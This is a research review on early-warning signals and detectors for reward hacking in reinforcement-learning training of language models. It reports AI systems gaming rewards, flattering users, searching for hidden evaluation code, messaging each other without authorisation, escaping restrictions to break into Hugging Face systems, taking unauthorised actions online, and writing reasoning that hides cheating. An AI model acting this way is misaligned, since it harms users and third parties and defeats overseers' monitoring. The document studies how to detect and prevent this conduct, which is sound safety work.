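The forecasts in code training were for loopholes that researchers had planted or already knew about. A developer training a model for release doesn't know in advance which flaw in the reward will matter, and often combines several rewards in one run. DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic have described what they noticed when such training went wrong. Their runs were much larger than the experiments, but their accounts seldom give the numbers needed to calculate a lead time.

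### DeepSeek-R1: rising reward and worse programming

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO in two stages. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the second stage lasted 1,700 steps and combined program-checked rewards for reasoning problems with reward models for general requests. An appendix reports that the policy exploited the helpfulness reward model, with the reward rising while results on Codeforces programming problems got worse.

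The signal was again a gap between reward and quality, but here it was visible only as quality fell, and the appendix has no alarm threshold or rule for identifying when hacking began. DeepSeek probably discovered the problem too late for the run in the appendix but in time to help with the released model. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of the second stage because it had found that more steps could lead to hacking.

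It is also unclear how much of the decline was over-optimisation. A helpfulness reward doesn't measure programming, so the policy might have become more helpful while losing some of its programming skill. Human ratings of its answers from the same run would have shown whether it had. A team that monitors an unrelated benchmark will probably get some false alarms from ordinary trade-offs between tasks.

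Monitoring response length might not have caught this case. DeepSeek had chosen the reward model's 66,000 training pairs so that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, and the policy still exploited the reward model. The KL divergence in the training log would also have been hard to interpret. In the first stage, DeepSeek replaced the reference model for the KL penalty with the latest policy every 400 steps. If the second stage kept this schedule, the last replacement came at step 1,600, so the final reading covered only 100 steps of change in the policy. An alarm based on distance from the original starting model would have needed a separate calculation.

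The same paper describes a training run in which a settings change would probably have set off a false alarm for response length. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps using only program-checked rewards. Around step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and performance jumped.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward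 signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

The only warning before release came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update in A/B tests, which compare versions of a model on small groups of users. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

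The A/B tests were less independent of the reward than they seemed because they measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If users tend to approve of flattery, flattery raises both the training reward and the test result. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness when all their members share an error.

OpenAI now says it will block a release because of qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. It doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it's unclear how many good updates this policy would block.

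### Goblins in the training data

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a smaller failure through several models. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI checked for the habit because users had complained about the model's overfamiliar manner and a safety researcher had noticed mentions of goblins. The habit had not shown up as a failed evaluation or a spike in a training metric.

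The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 used such words even more. OpenAI then found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. The company compared training responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored the responses with those words higher.

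This comparison resembles an advantage calculation, since it shows which of several answers to the same prompt get higher rewards. A team could run it early in training, before a phrase becomes common, but would need to know which phrase to look for. OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had started training, too late to keep the habit out of that model.

The signal carried over between prompts. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only when those instructions were present. Someone monitoring ordinary conversations could have seen the trend, though it started from a much lower level there.

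However, a sudden change in vocabulary is not a reliable warning sign of reward hacking. The word "wait" was nearly absent from R1-Zero's reflections early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek treats this as a sign of better reasoning. A monitor that flags unusual growth in a word's frequency would have flagged both "goblin" and "wait", and a person would still have had to determine which was a problem.

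### Cheating that OpenAI found in retrospect

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their restrictions during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An internal research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes signs of trouble in a training run that contributed to this model. As training continued, agents more often searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected system settings and probed the limits of their tools. Severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents also became more frequent.

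These trends might have made good early-warning signals, but OpenAI identified them only after the incident, using monitors that read the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts). It had improved these monitors after learning what to look for. OpenAI doesn't report what the earlier monitors showed, so its account doesn't establish that anyone could have recognised the trends during training.

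There was a simpler warning at the time. In late May, about six weeks before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it should not have had. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not learn how significant this observation was. As with GPT-4o, people noticed a warning sign in time, but the company did not act on it.

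OpenAI also estimates that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is the closest any of these accounts comes to reporting a lead time, but the alarm would have come during evaluation, not training. OpenAI doesn't report the system's false-alarm rate, which matters because its new procedure expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has built a similar tool.

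OpenAI described an older example of such a monitor in a post on chain-of-thought monitoring. During a training run, the monitor showed two large spikes in flagged behaviour, each from a hack that affected nearly all training environments. The team noticed both hacks, but a spike that large means the exploit has already spread.

The Hugging Face investigation suggests that the share of tasks a policy never solves honestly might indicate where hacking is likely, and a team could measure this in advance. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there. Wu and Tang similarly attributed the return of hacking in their code experiments to a shortage of reward for honest solutions. The measure would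 need testing on training runs, where many unsolved tasks are simply hard and become solvable later.

### Anthropic's audits and a controlled study

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute saw Claude Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions on the internet. In June, before these disclosures, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 in its system card as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests.

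In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests, including a security exercise that can't be solved within the permitted scope. These tests might catch a similar model before release, but because they run on a trained model, they can't show when during training the problem began.

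Anthropic has used impossible programming tasks to test models for hacking. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model hacked on 37.5% of such tasks, compared with 45.0% for Opus 4.6. The comparison shows progress between models but does not establish what rate should trigger an alarm.

The same system card names a signal that Anthropic measured during training. According to *Section 4b* of the summary, an automated pipeline periodically sampled transcripts and looked for sparse-autoencoder features that represent concepts such as reward hacking and deception. This applies the internal measurements from small experiments to a production run. Judging whether the signal gives early warning would require knowing when the features became more active relative to the first hacks, and how active they are in healthy runs.

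Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training environments partly to install real-time monitoring. It did so after the incidents, not in response to a warning from the training runs.

In an earlier Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on production coding environments that they knew to be vulnerable. Its scores on separate tests for behaviour such as deception and sabotage rose sharply when it learned to hack, not before, so tests for sabotage would not have given advance notice of the hacks. A rising hack rate is better seen as a warning about the other misbehaviour.

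### When a warning signal becomes a penalty

When a monitor is part of the reward, the policy can learn hacks that the monitor misses, which can make the monitor less useful as a warning. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found this with probes and LLM judges. Length, KL divergence and distance in a reward model's latent space are also used as penalties, but they don't all fail in the same way.

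A policy can't fake its word count, but a length penalty can change which hacks still increase reward. Suppose the penalty subtracts 0.01 from the reward for each extra word. A hack that gains 0.5 by adding 100 words now loses 0.5 overall, while one that gains 0.3 by adding ten words still gains 0.2. The penalty therefore leaves the hack that is harder to detect from length. A hard limit can also flatten the length curve, as in the legal-reasoning experiment. Correcting the reward model is a safer way to preserve length as a warning signal, because it removes the reason for padding without pushing length down directly.

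KL divergence can also be calculated exactly, apart from sampling error, and the runs of Gao and colleagues suggest that it can remain a useful warning signal under a KL penalty. It would stop being useful if the trainer adjusted the penalty to hold KL at a target, because KL would then stay near the target whether or not the model was reward hacking.

A KL penalty might also make a model's written reasoning a weaker signal of hacking. Golechha, Black and Bloom, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, told open models about vulnerabilities in a coding environment and asked the models not to exploit them. The models learned to hack anyway. Their written reasoning matched their behavior in the run without a KL penalty, but not in the run with one. The penalty may have discouraged the model from writing openly about cheating, since the starting model would seldom have written such text.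 With only two runs, the difference could also be due to chance.

The general warning applies most directly to latent distance. InfoRM, the reward model behind the Mahalanobis measure, learns where to place responses in its latent space and can misplace them. A policy penalised for distance could find bad responses that InfoRM places close to normal ones. A team that uses the penalty should therefore check the policy with a measurement not used in training.

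Developers can also put a monitor's input into the reward by accident, and may then wrongly believe that the monitor's signal is independent of training. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its training runs had graded the chain of thought, which it tries to avoid. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could read the affected models' reasoning, but expects that enough pressure of this kind would cause one. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely accepts this evidence. Anthropic made a similar error, which exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says the error went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models.

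### Missing runs and private rewards

Developers mostly publish these accounts because something went wrong. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, ten of which turn out badly, and its testers have doubts about eight of the bad models and 30 of the good ones. If the developer ignores every doubt and reports all ten failures, readers will see that the testers were right about eight of them, but not that only 8 of the testers' 38 doubts (21%) were justified.

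Selection can also make a signal look worse than it is. If testers correctly warn of eight failures out of ten and the company quietly fixes those models, only the two missed failures become public. The testers would appear to miss every failure, despite a recall of 80%. An account of a single failure can prove that a signal missed it or that people ignored the signal, but it can't establish the signal's recall, precision or false-alarm rate.

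The accounts also don't describe the setups well enough to test whether a signal carries over. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI doesn't give the weight of the thumbs-up reward, name the RL algorithm, or publish proxy reward, length or KL divergence. DeepSeek discloses much more, including its algorithm and the size of its preference dataset, but it shows the over-optimised run in only one plot. Another team could copy the practice of comparing reward with an outside benchmark, but it would have to find its own threshold.

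## Detectors tested on several algorithms, evaluators or tasks

A few research teams have tried a single detector on several tasks, reward sources or algorithms. This comes closer to testing whether a warning carries over than developers' accounts do, since each of those describes training at one company. Most of these detectors classify individual responses or finished policies, so even an accurate one might not give a warning before hacking becomes widespread.

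### Abrupt changes in simulated environments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this problem in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, before RL on language models became common. They trained agents in four simulated environments: traffic control, COVID policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards. Some gave a goal the wrong weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of the environment.

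Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward, and in four of these cases the fall was abrupt. In one traffic simulation, cars had to merge onto a highway. The true reward penalised long commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small policies let their cars merge, but larger ones stopped them on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast and left those cars stuck.

Pan and colleagues conclude that such jumps come with little warning and that extrapolating trends won't reveal all of them. But they found the jumps mainly by comparing policies of different sizes, not by following one run, so their result is better evidence that hacking can appear suddenly when a team moves to a larger policy than that it appears suddenly during training. The proxy and true rewards were also positively correlated in most environments, even for policies that hacked, so a good correlation early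 in training would not have ruled out hacking later.

The researchers then created a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector gets a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must identify other policies whose true reward is unacceptably low. At regular intervals in a simulation, it compares the probabilities that the trusted policy and the policy being tested give to each action. The researchers tried two measures of distance, Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger, and took either the average or the range of the distances over the simulation. This resembles measuring KL divergence from the starting model. The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

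| Environment and flaw | Bad policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weight | 7 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Highway merge, partial coverage | 9 of 16 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Highway merge, wrong quantity | 7 of 23 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 9 of 12 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

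No measure worked on every task. Mean Jensen-Shannon distance did best on the bottleneck but slightly worse than guessing on COVID, although both used policies trained with PPO. The samples are also small. The detector that scored 0.88 on COVID did so by ranking 37 of 42 pairs correctly.

The paper's F1 scores look better, but they use the best threshold for each task, chosen after the fact. In the first row, all three measures have an F1 of 0.824, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies. The researchers used other RL algorithms for glucose and Atari, but did not test the detectors on those tasks.

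### The Evaluator Stress Test

If a response deserves its score, it should keep most of that score when only its layout changes. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, build a detector on this idea. For each response, the test works as follows:

1. Rewrite the response five times with a new layout, for example turning paragraphs into bullet points, and keep the content. The average drop in the judge's score is F.
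2. Rewrite it five times by paraphrasing it or extracting the key information, and keep the layout. The average drop in score is C.
3. Check automatically that the rewrites preserve the meaning.
4. Compute G = F / (F + C + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Flag the response if G is above 0.6.

In the paper's example of a good response, F is 0.08 and C is 0.15, so G is 0.35 and the test doesn't flag it. But because G is a ratio, it doesn't measure how much the layout affects the score. A response with F = 0.02 and C = 0.01 has a G of 0.67 and would count as gaming, although neither change affected its score much.

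Negative values also cause a problem. In the paper's example of gaming, the paraphrases scored higher than the original, so F is 0.31, C is −0.12 and G is 1.63, although the paper defines G as lying between 0 and 1. If F were 0.10 and C stayed the same, G would be −5 and the test would miss the response. The paper also offers a proof that a high G guarantees a gap between judge score and true quality, but the proof drops a term, so it holds only if the judge doesn't underrate the reformatted response.

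### Five algorithms, but a different set of detectors

The first of two sets of experiments by Akter and colleagues covers 15 simulated environments, including Atari games and robot control, and five RL algorithms: PPO, SAC, DQN, A3C and Rainbow. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found hacking in 21.3% of them. The paper reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for the stress test, which would imply a false-alarm rate of about 6%.

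These figures don't appear to come from the stress test. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), reports the same precision, recall and scores for each type of hacking for a set of six detectors, which the 2026 paper's appendix also describes. None of the six perturbs anything. For example, one looks for unusual sequences of actions, and another for interference with the reward code. Two need the true reward to compare with the proxy, and removing either lowers the F1 score from 0.80 to 0.76.

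The results are therefore not evidence that the perturbation test works in these environments. They also can't show whether the six detectors work equally well with every algorithm, because neither paper reports detection scores by algorithm. The papers do report hacking rates, which ranged from 17.8% with SAC to 26.4% with A3C. If recall and the false-alarm rate were the same for these two algorithms, precision would be about 74% for SAC and 83% for A3C.

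The 2026 paper tests how well detectors transfer between Atari, robot control and grid navigation. Detectors trained on one of these environment types and tested on another had F1 scores 10 to 18 points lower than detectors trained and tested on the same type.

It is also unclear whether the alarms came before or after hacking began. The 2026 paper lists an early warning of 2.1 checkpoints for these experiments, but the 2025 paper reports delays of 8.7 to 15.2 episodes from the onset of hacking to its detection.

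### Two judges and two training methods

The second set of experiments uses language models on four tasks: summarising, following instructions, refusing unsafe requests and answering questions with citations. Akter and colleagues trained Llama-3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with DPO or RLHF, against GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B as the judge. This gives 32 conditions, each with ten checkpoints. People labelled 1,200 pairs of responses.

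The detector in this paper combines the perturbation test with two others. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and the other checks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. The headline figures, 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, match a single condition, in which the smaller model was trained with DPO against GPT-4 on summarisation. The pooled figures are lower, at 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall.

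The table gives averages over the 16 conditions that share each judge or training method.

| | Precision | Recall | Responses gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 73.9% | 77.4% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3-70B as judge | 71.4% | 74.9% | 16.7% |
| DPO | 73.3% | 76.7% | 18.7% |
| RLHF | 72.1% | 75.5% | 17.0% |

Performance barely changes between rows, which is encouraging. But if the labelled pairs were spread evenly, each condition had only about 38, of which six or seven involved gaming, so the results for single conditions are very uncertain. The paper doesn't name the RL algorithm used for RLHF, so the comparison with DPO can't show whether the detector would work equally well under PPO and GRPO.

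Removing the perturbation test lowers the combined detector's F1 score from 0.734 to 0.694, so the test contributes less than the paper's title suggests. It works only on exploits that involve layout. Akter and colleagues collected 150 examples each of confident false claims, agreement with a mistaken user and invented citations. The perturbation test found 12% to 18% of them, and the correlation tracker found 67% to 71%.

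### A lead time that depends on human ratings

Akter and colleagues report that the correlation tracker raised alarms a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. In half of the cases, the lead was two to four checkpoints. In summarisation runs with DPO, the correlation between judge and human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 for GPT-4 and from 0.79 to 0.58 for Llama. The tracker raised the alarm at checkpoint 4 for GPT-4 and checkpoint 3 for Llama.

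A team would struggle to reproduce this lead. The paper's protocol reserves checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration, and they cannot trigger an alarm. If the median lead applies to these two runs, people noticed the decline at about checkpoint 6 or 7. A detector that had to wait until checkpoint 6 would then have given almost no notice.

The lead is also longer because the researchers count a decline only once the human win rate falls below 50%, so a drop from 60% to 51% doesn't qualify. Measuring the correlation requires human ratings of the policy's current responses, which a team could use to track quality directly.

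### Which thresholds stayed the same

The researchers set the thresholds on the smaller Llama model and applied them unchanged to three other models. Few studies test thresholds this way.

| Model | F1 with the same thresholds |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.732 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.775 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.741 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.727 |

Moving the detector from one judge to the other lowered F1 by about two points, and moving it between tasks lowered F1 by at most about two. With three new kinds of rewriting, such as changing the order of sentences, F1 fell from 0.734 to 0.709 at the same threshold. Refitting the threshold raised it to 0.721.

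These tests appear to be the broadest evidence covered here that a threshold can carry over, but they measure how well the detector classifies responses. The lead time comes from an alarm that sets its limit for each run from that run's calibration data. No experiment in the paper moves an alarm threshold to a new setup and reports both its lead time and its false-alarm rate.

Akter and colleagues also conclude that correlation tracking transfers directly between the simulated environments and language models, with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.80. However, the alarm threshold does not transfer with the method. In the simulated environments, the alarm is triggered when the correlation drops by more than 0.5. In the two summarisation runs, the correlation dropped by 0.23 and 0.21 over the whole of training, so that threshold would never have triggered an alarm.

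### How early the reasoning earns the reward

TRACE, one of the baselines in the gradient-fingerprint experiments, needs no human ratings. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the idea that using a loophole usually takes less reasoning than solving the problem. A model that has found a loophole may still write a long and plausible derivation, but it can give the rewarded answer without most of it. The method has three steps:

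1. Cut the model's reasoning off at several points, such as 10%, 20% and 30% of its length.
2. At each point, make the model answer immediately and measure the average proxy reward.
3. Plot this reward against the share of reasoning used and calculate the area under the curve.

Suppose an honest model's average reward stays at 0 until it has used 80% of its reasoning, then rises steadily to 1. The area under its reward curve is 0.1. If a hacking model's average reward rises steadily to 1 over the first 20% and stays there, the area is 0.9.

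To test TRACE, the researchers planted two kinds of loophole in mathematics and coding problems. In the first, the prompt contained the answer, which in mathematics they disguised as a problem ID. In the second, the checker wrongly accepted any negative number in mathematics and any program containing the word "else". They call the second kind reward-model loopholes, but both checkers were programs, so TRACE's performance with a trained reward model is unknown. They trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes with RLOO and report the same trend with GRPO.

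In mathematics runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, the score rose sharply once the model began to hack and stayed low in a run without the loophole. Reasoning length and KL divergence changed in much the same way in both runs. This is unusually direct evidence against those two signals as signs of hacking, because both runs used the same model on the same task.

The threshold is the starting model's average score, so a team can calculate it in any new setup before training, without examples of hacking. The rule carries over, although the number changes. The average works better for judging a whole checkpoint than a single response, because many of the starting model's honest responses will score above it.

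Once hacking was established, TRACE classified responses well. In tests on a single hacking model, with and without the leaked answers, its F1 score was close to 1 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for a language model reading the reasoning. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the language model less than 0.1. When only a quarter or half of the mathematics training data contained a loophole, TRACE still scored above 0.8.

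TRACE seems to be less accurate early on, when a warning would be most useful, than after hacking has spread. The mathematics test began only after the hacking model's reward had passed that of a clean model. TRACE did much worse in the early steps of the gradient-fingerprint experiments, which used a similar loophole in mathematics, although the models and scoring may differ.

Several changes of setup could also make the threshold unreliable:

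- If the starting model already uses leaked answers, its average is too high and the detector will miss hacks.
- If training teaches the model to keep reasoning after it has found the answer, honest responses will score higher and cause false alarms.
- On multiple-choice questions, a model can often guess the answer without any reasoning.
- In one coding setup, a 1.5-billion-parameter model hacked without writing any reasoning, so there was nothing to cut off.

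More complicated loopholes may need a detector other than TRACE. When the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a sum the model had to work out, hacking took longer to emerge, but the model wrote down the calculation, so a monitor reading the text could detect the hack. Such hacks would probably be harder for TRACE to detect because they take more reasoning.

### An auditor trained against a hacker

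The Polynomaly and TRACE tests change the task but keep the detector's design. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the PRIME researchers, tested whether a detector trained on one type of hack can recognise another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, they trained two networks against each other and kept the reward model fixed. The Hacker is a language model trained with PPO to get high proxy scores and evade detection. The Auditor reads the reward model's last hidden layer and estimates the probability that a response is genuine.

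The Auditor needs examples of hacks, but a high-scoring response from the Hacker may simply be good. The researchers therefore give each one a suspicion score,

S = (1 − C) · E

where E measures how far the response outscores the one people preferred, and is zero if it doesn't. C compares two directions in the hidden layer, from the rejected response to the preferred one and from the rejected response to the Hacker's. A response is suspicious if it earns extra reward by moving in a different direction from the one people liked.

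The experiments cover three types of hack: sycophancy, excessive length and gaming the tests in code. Auditors tested on the type they were trained on had AUCs of 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length and 0.84 for code. Auditors trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, still had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. When either the training or the test type was code and the other was not, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62, not much better than guessing.

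Hacking spread more readily. A Hacker trained only on code gave sycophantic answers 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2% before training. A team that monitors for one exploit may therefore miss others that develop alongside it.

The Auditor also reduced hacking when the researchers multiplied the reward by a power of its estimate, so that suspicious responses scored lower. An Auditor trained on sycophancy lowered the code gaming rate from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code lowered it to 19.6%. Even a poor detector can therefore be useful as a penalty, so a penalty that reduces hacking is weak evidence that the detector is accurate.

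The paper also reports that, among high-scoring responses, the Auditor wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of genuine ones and missed 5% to 9% of hacks. Error rates that low would require an AUC of at least 0.85, but all three AUCs reported for the same types of hack are lower, so the error rates must come from an easier set of responses.

The researchers tested three policy models but only one RL algorithm, PPO. The Auditor reads the hidden layer of a particular reward model, so a team using a different reward model would probably have to retrain the Auditor. The researchers don't report a lead time, but their training curves suggest that it would depend on the type of hack. True performance diverged from the proxy late for sycophancy, peaked early and then declined for length, and collapsed soonest and most suddenly for code.

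### The detectors compared

The table compares the main detectors. A threshold counts as kept if the researchers used it unchanged in a new setup. The last column shows whether another paper in the table retested the detector, so there may be replications in papers outside the table.

| Detector | Reward source | Training algorithm | Models and tasks | Timing | Threshold | Tested again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
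| Distance from a trusted policy | Hand-written proxies | PPO | Small control policies; traffic, COVID | Finished policies only | Best value chosen for each task | No |
| Six-detector set | Simulator rewards | PPO, SAC, DQN, A3C, Rainbow | Agents in 15 environments | Papers conflict | Fitted to labelled episodes; less accurate in new types of environment | No |
| Evaluator Stress Test and two other detectors | Two LLM judges | DPO, unnamed RLHF algorithm | Llama, Mistral, Qwen; four language tasks | Advance, median three checkpoints, using human ratings | Kept for classifying responses; reset in each run for the early alarm | No |
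| TRACE | Program checks with planted loopholes | RLOO, GRPO | Qwen2.5; mathematics, code | Concurrent | Recalculated from each starting model | Yes, as a baseline for GRIFT |
| Auditor | Trained reward models | PPO | Two Llama models, one Qwen; three types of hack | Concurrent | No transfer test at a fixed threshold | No |
| Mahalanobis Outlier Probability | Trained reward models | PPO | Four models; mainly dialogue | Early enough to stop training, lead time not given | Not given for a whole run | No |
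| Energy loss | Trained reward models | PPO | Four models; dialogue, summaries | Concurrent | None given | No |
| GRIFT | Program checks | GRPO for logic | Small Qwen models; mathematics, code, logic | Concurrent, before hacks dominate | New clusters at each checkpoint | No |
| Self-internalisation gap | LLM judges with rubrics | GRPO | Qwen2.5, three sizes; medicine, science | Roughly concurrent with the quality peak | None; uses the signal's own peak | No |
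| CHERRL agent | LLM judge with a planted bias | GRPO | Qwen3-4B; instructions, medicine | Retrospective | None; the agent estimates the onset | No |
| PRIME joint score | Flawed unit tests | GRPO | Timing from one 14B Qwen model; code | Advance, 40 steps before sustained hacking | Descriptive; did not carry over to a corrected reward | No |
| SimHack | Flawed program checks | GRPO | Qwen3, two sizes; code | Forecast before training | Fitted parameters kept across model sizes and recipes | No |
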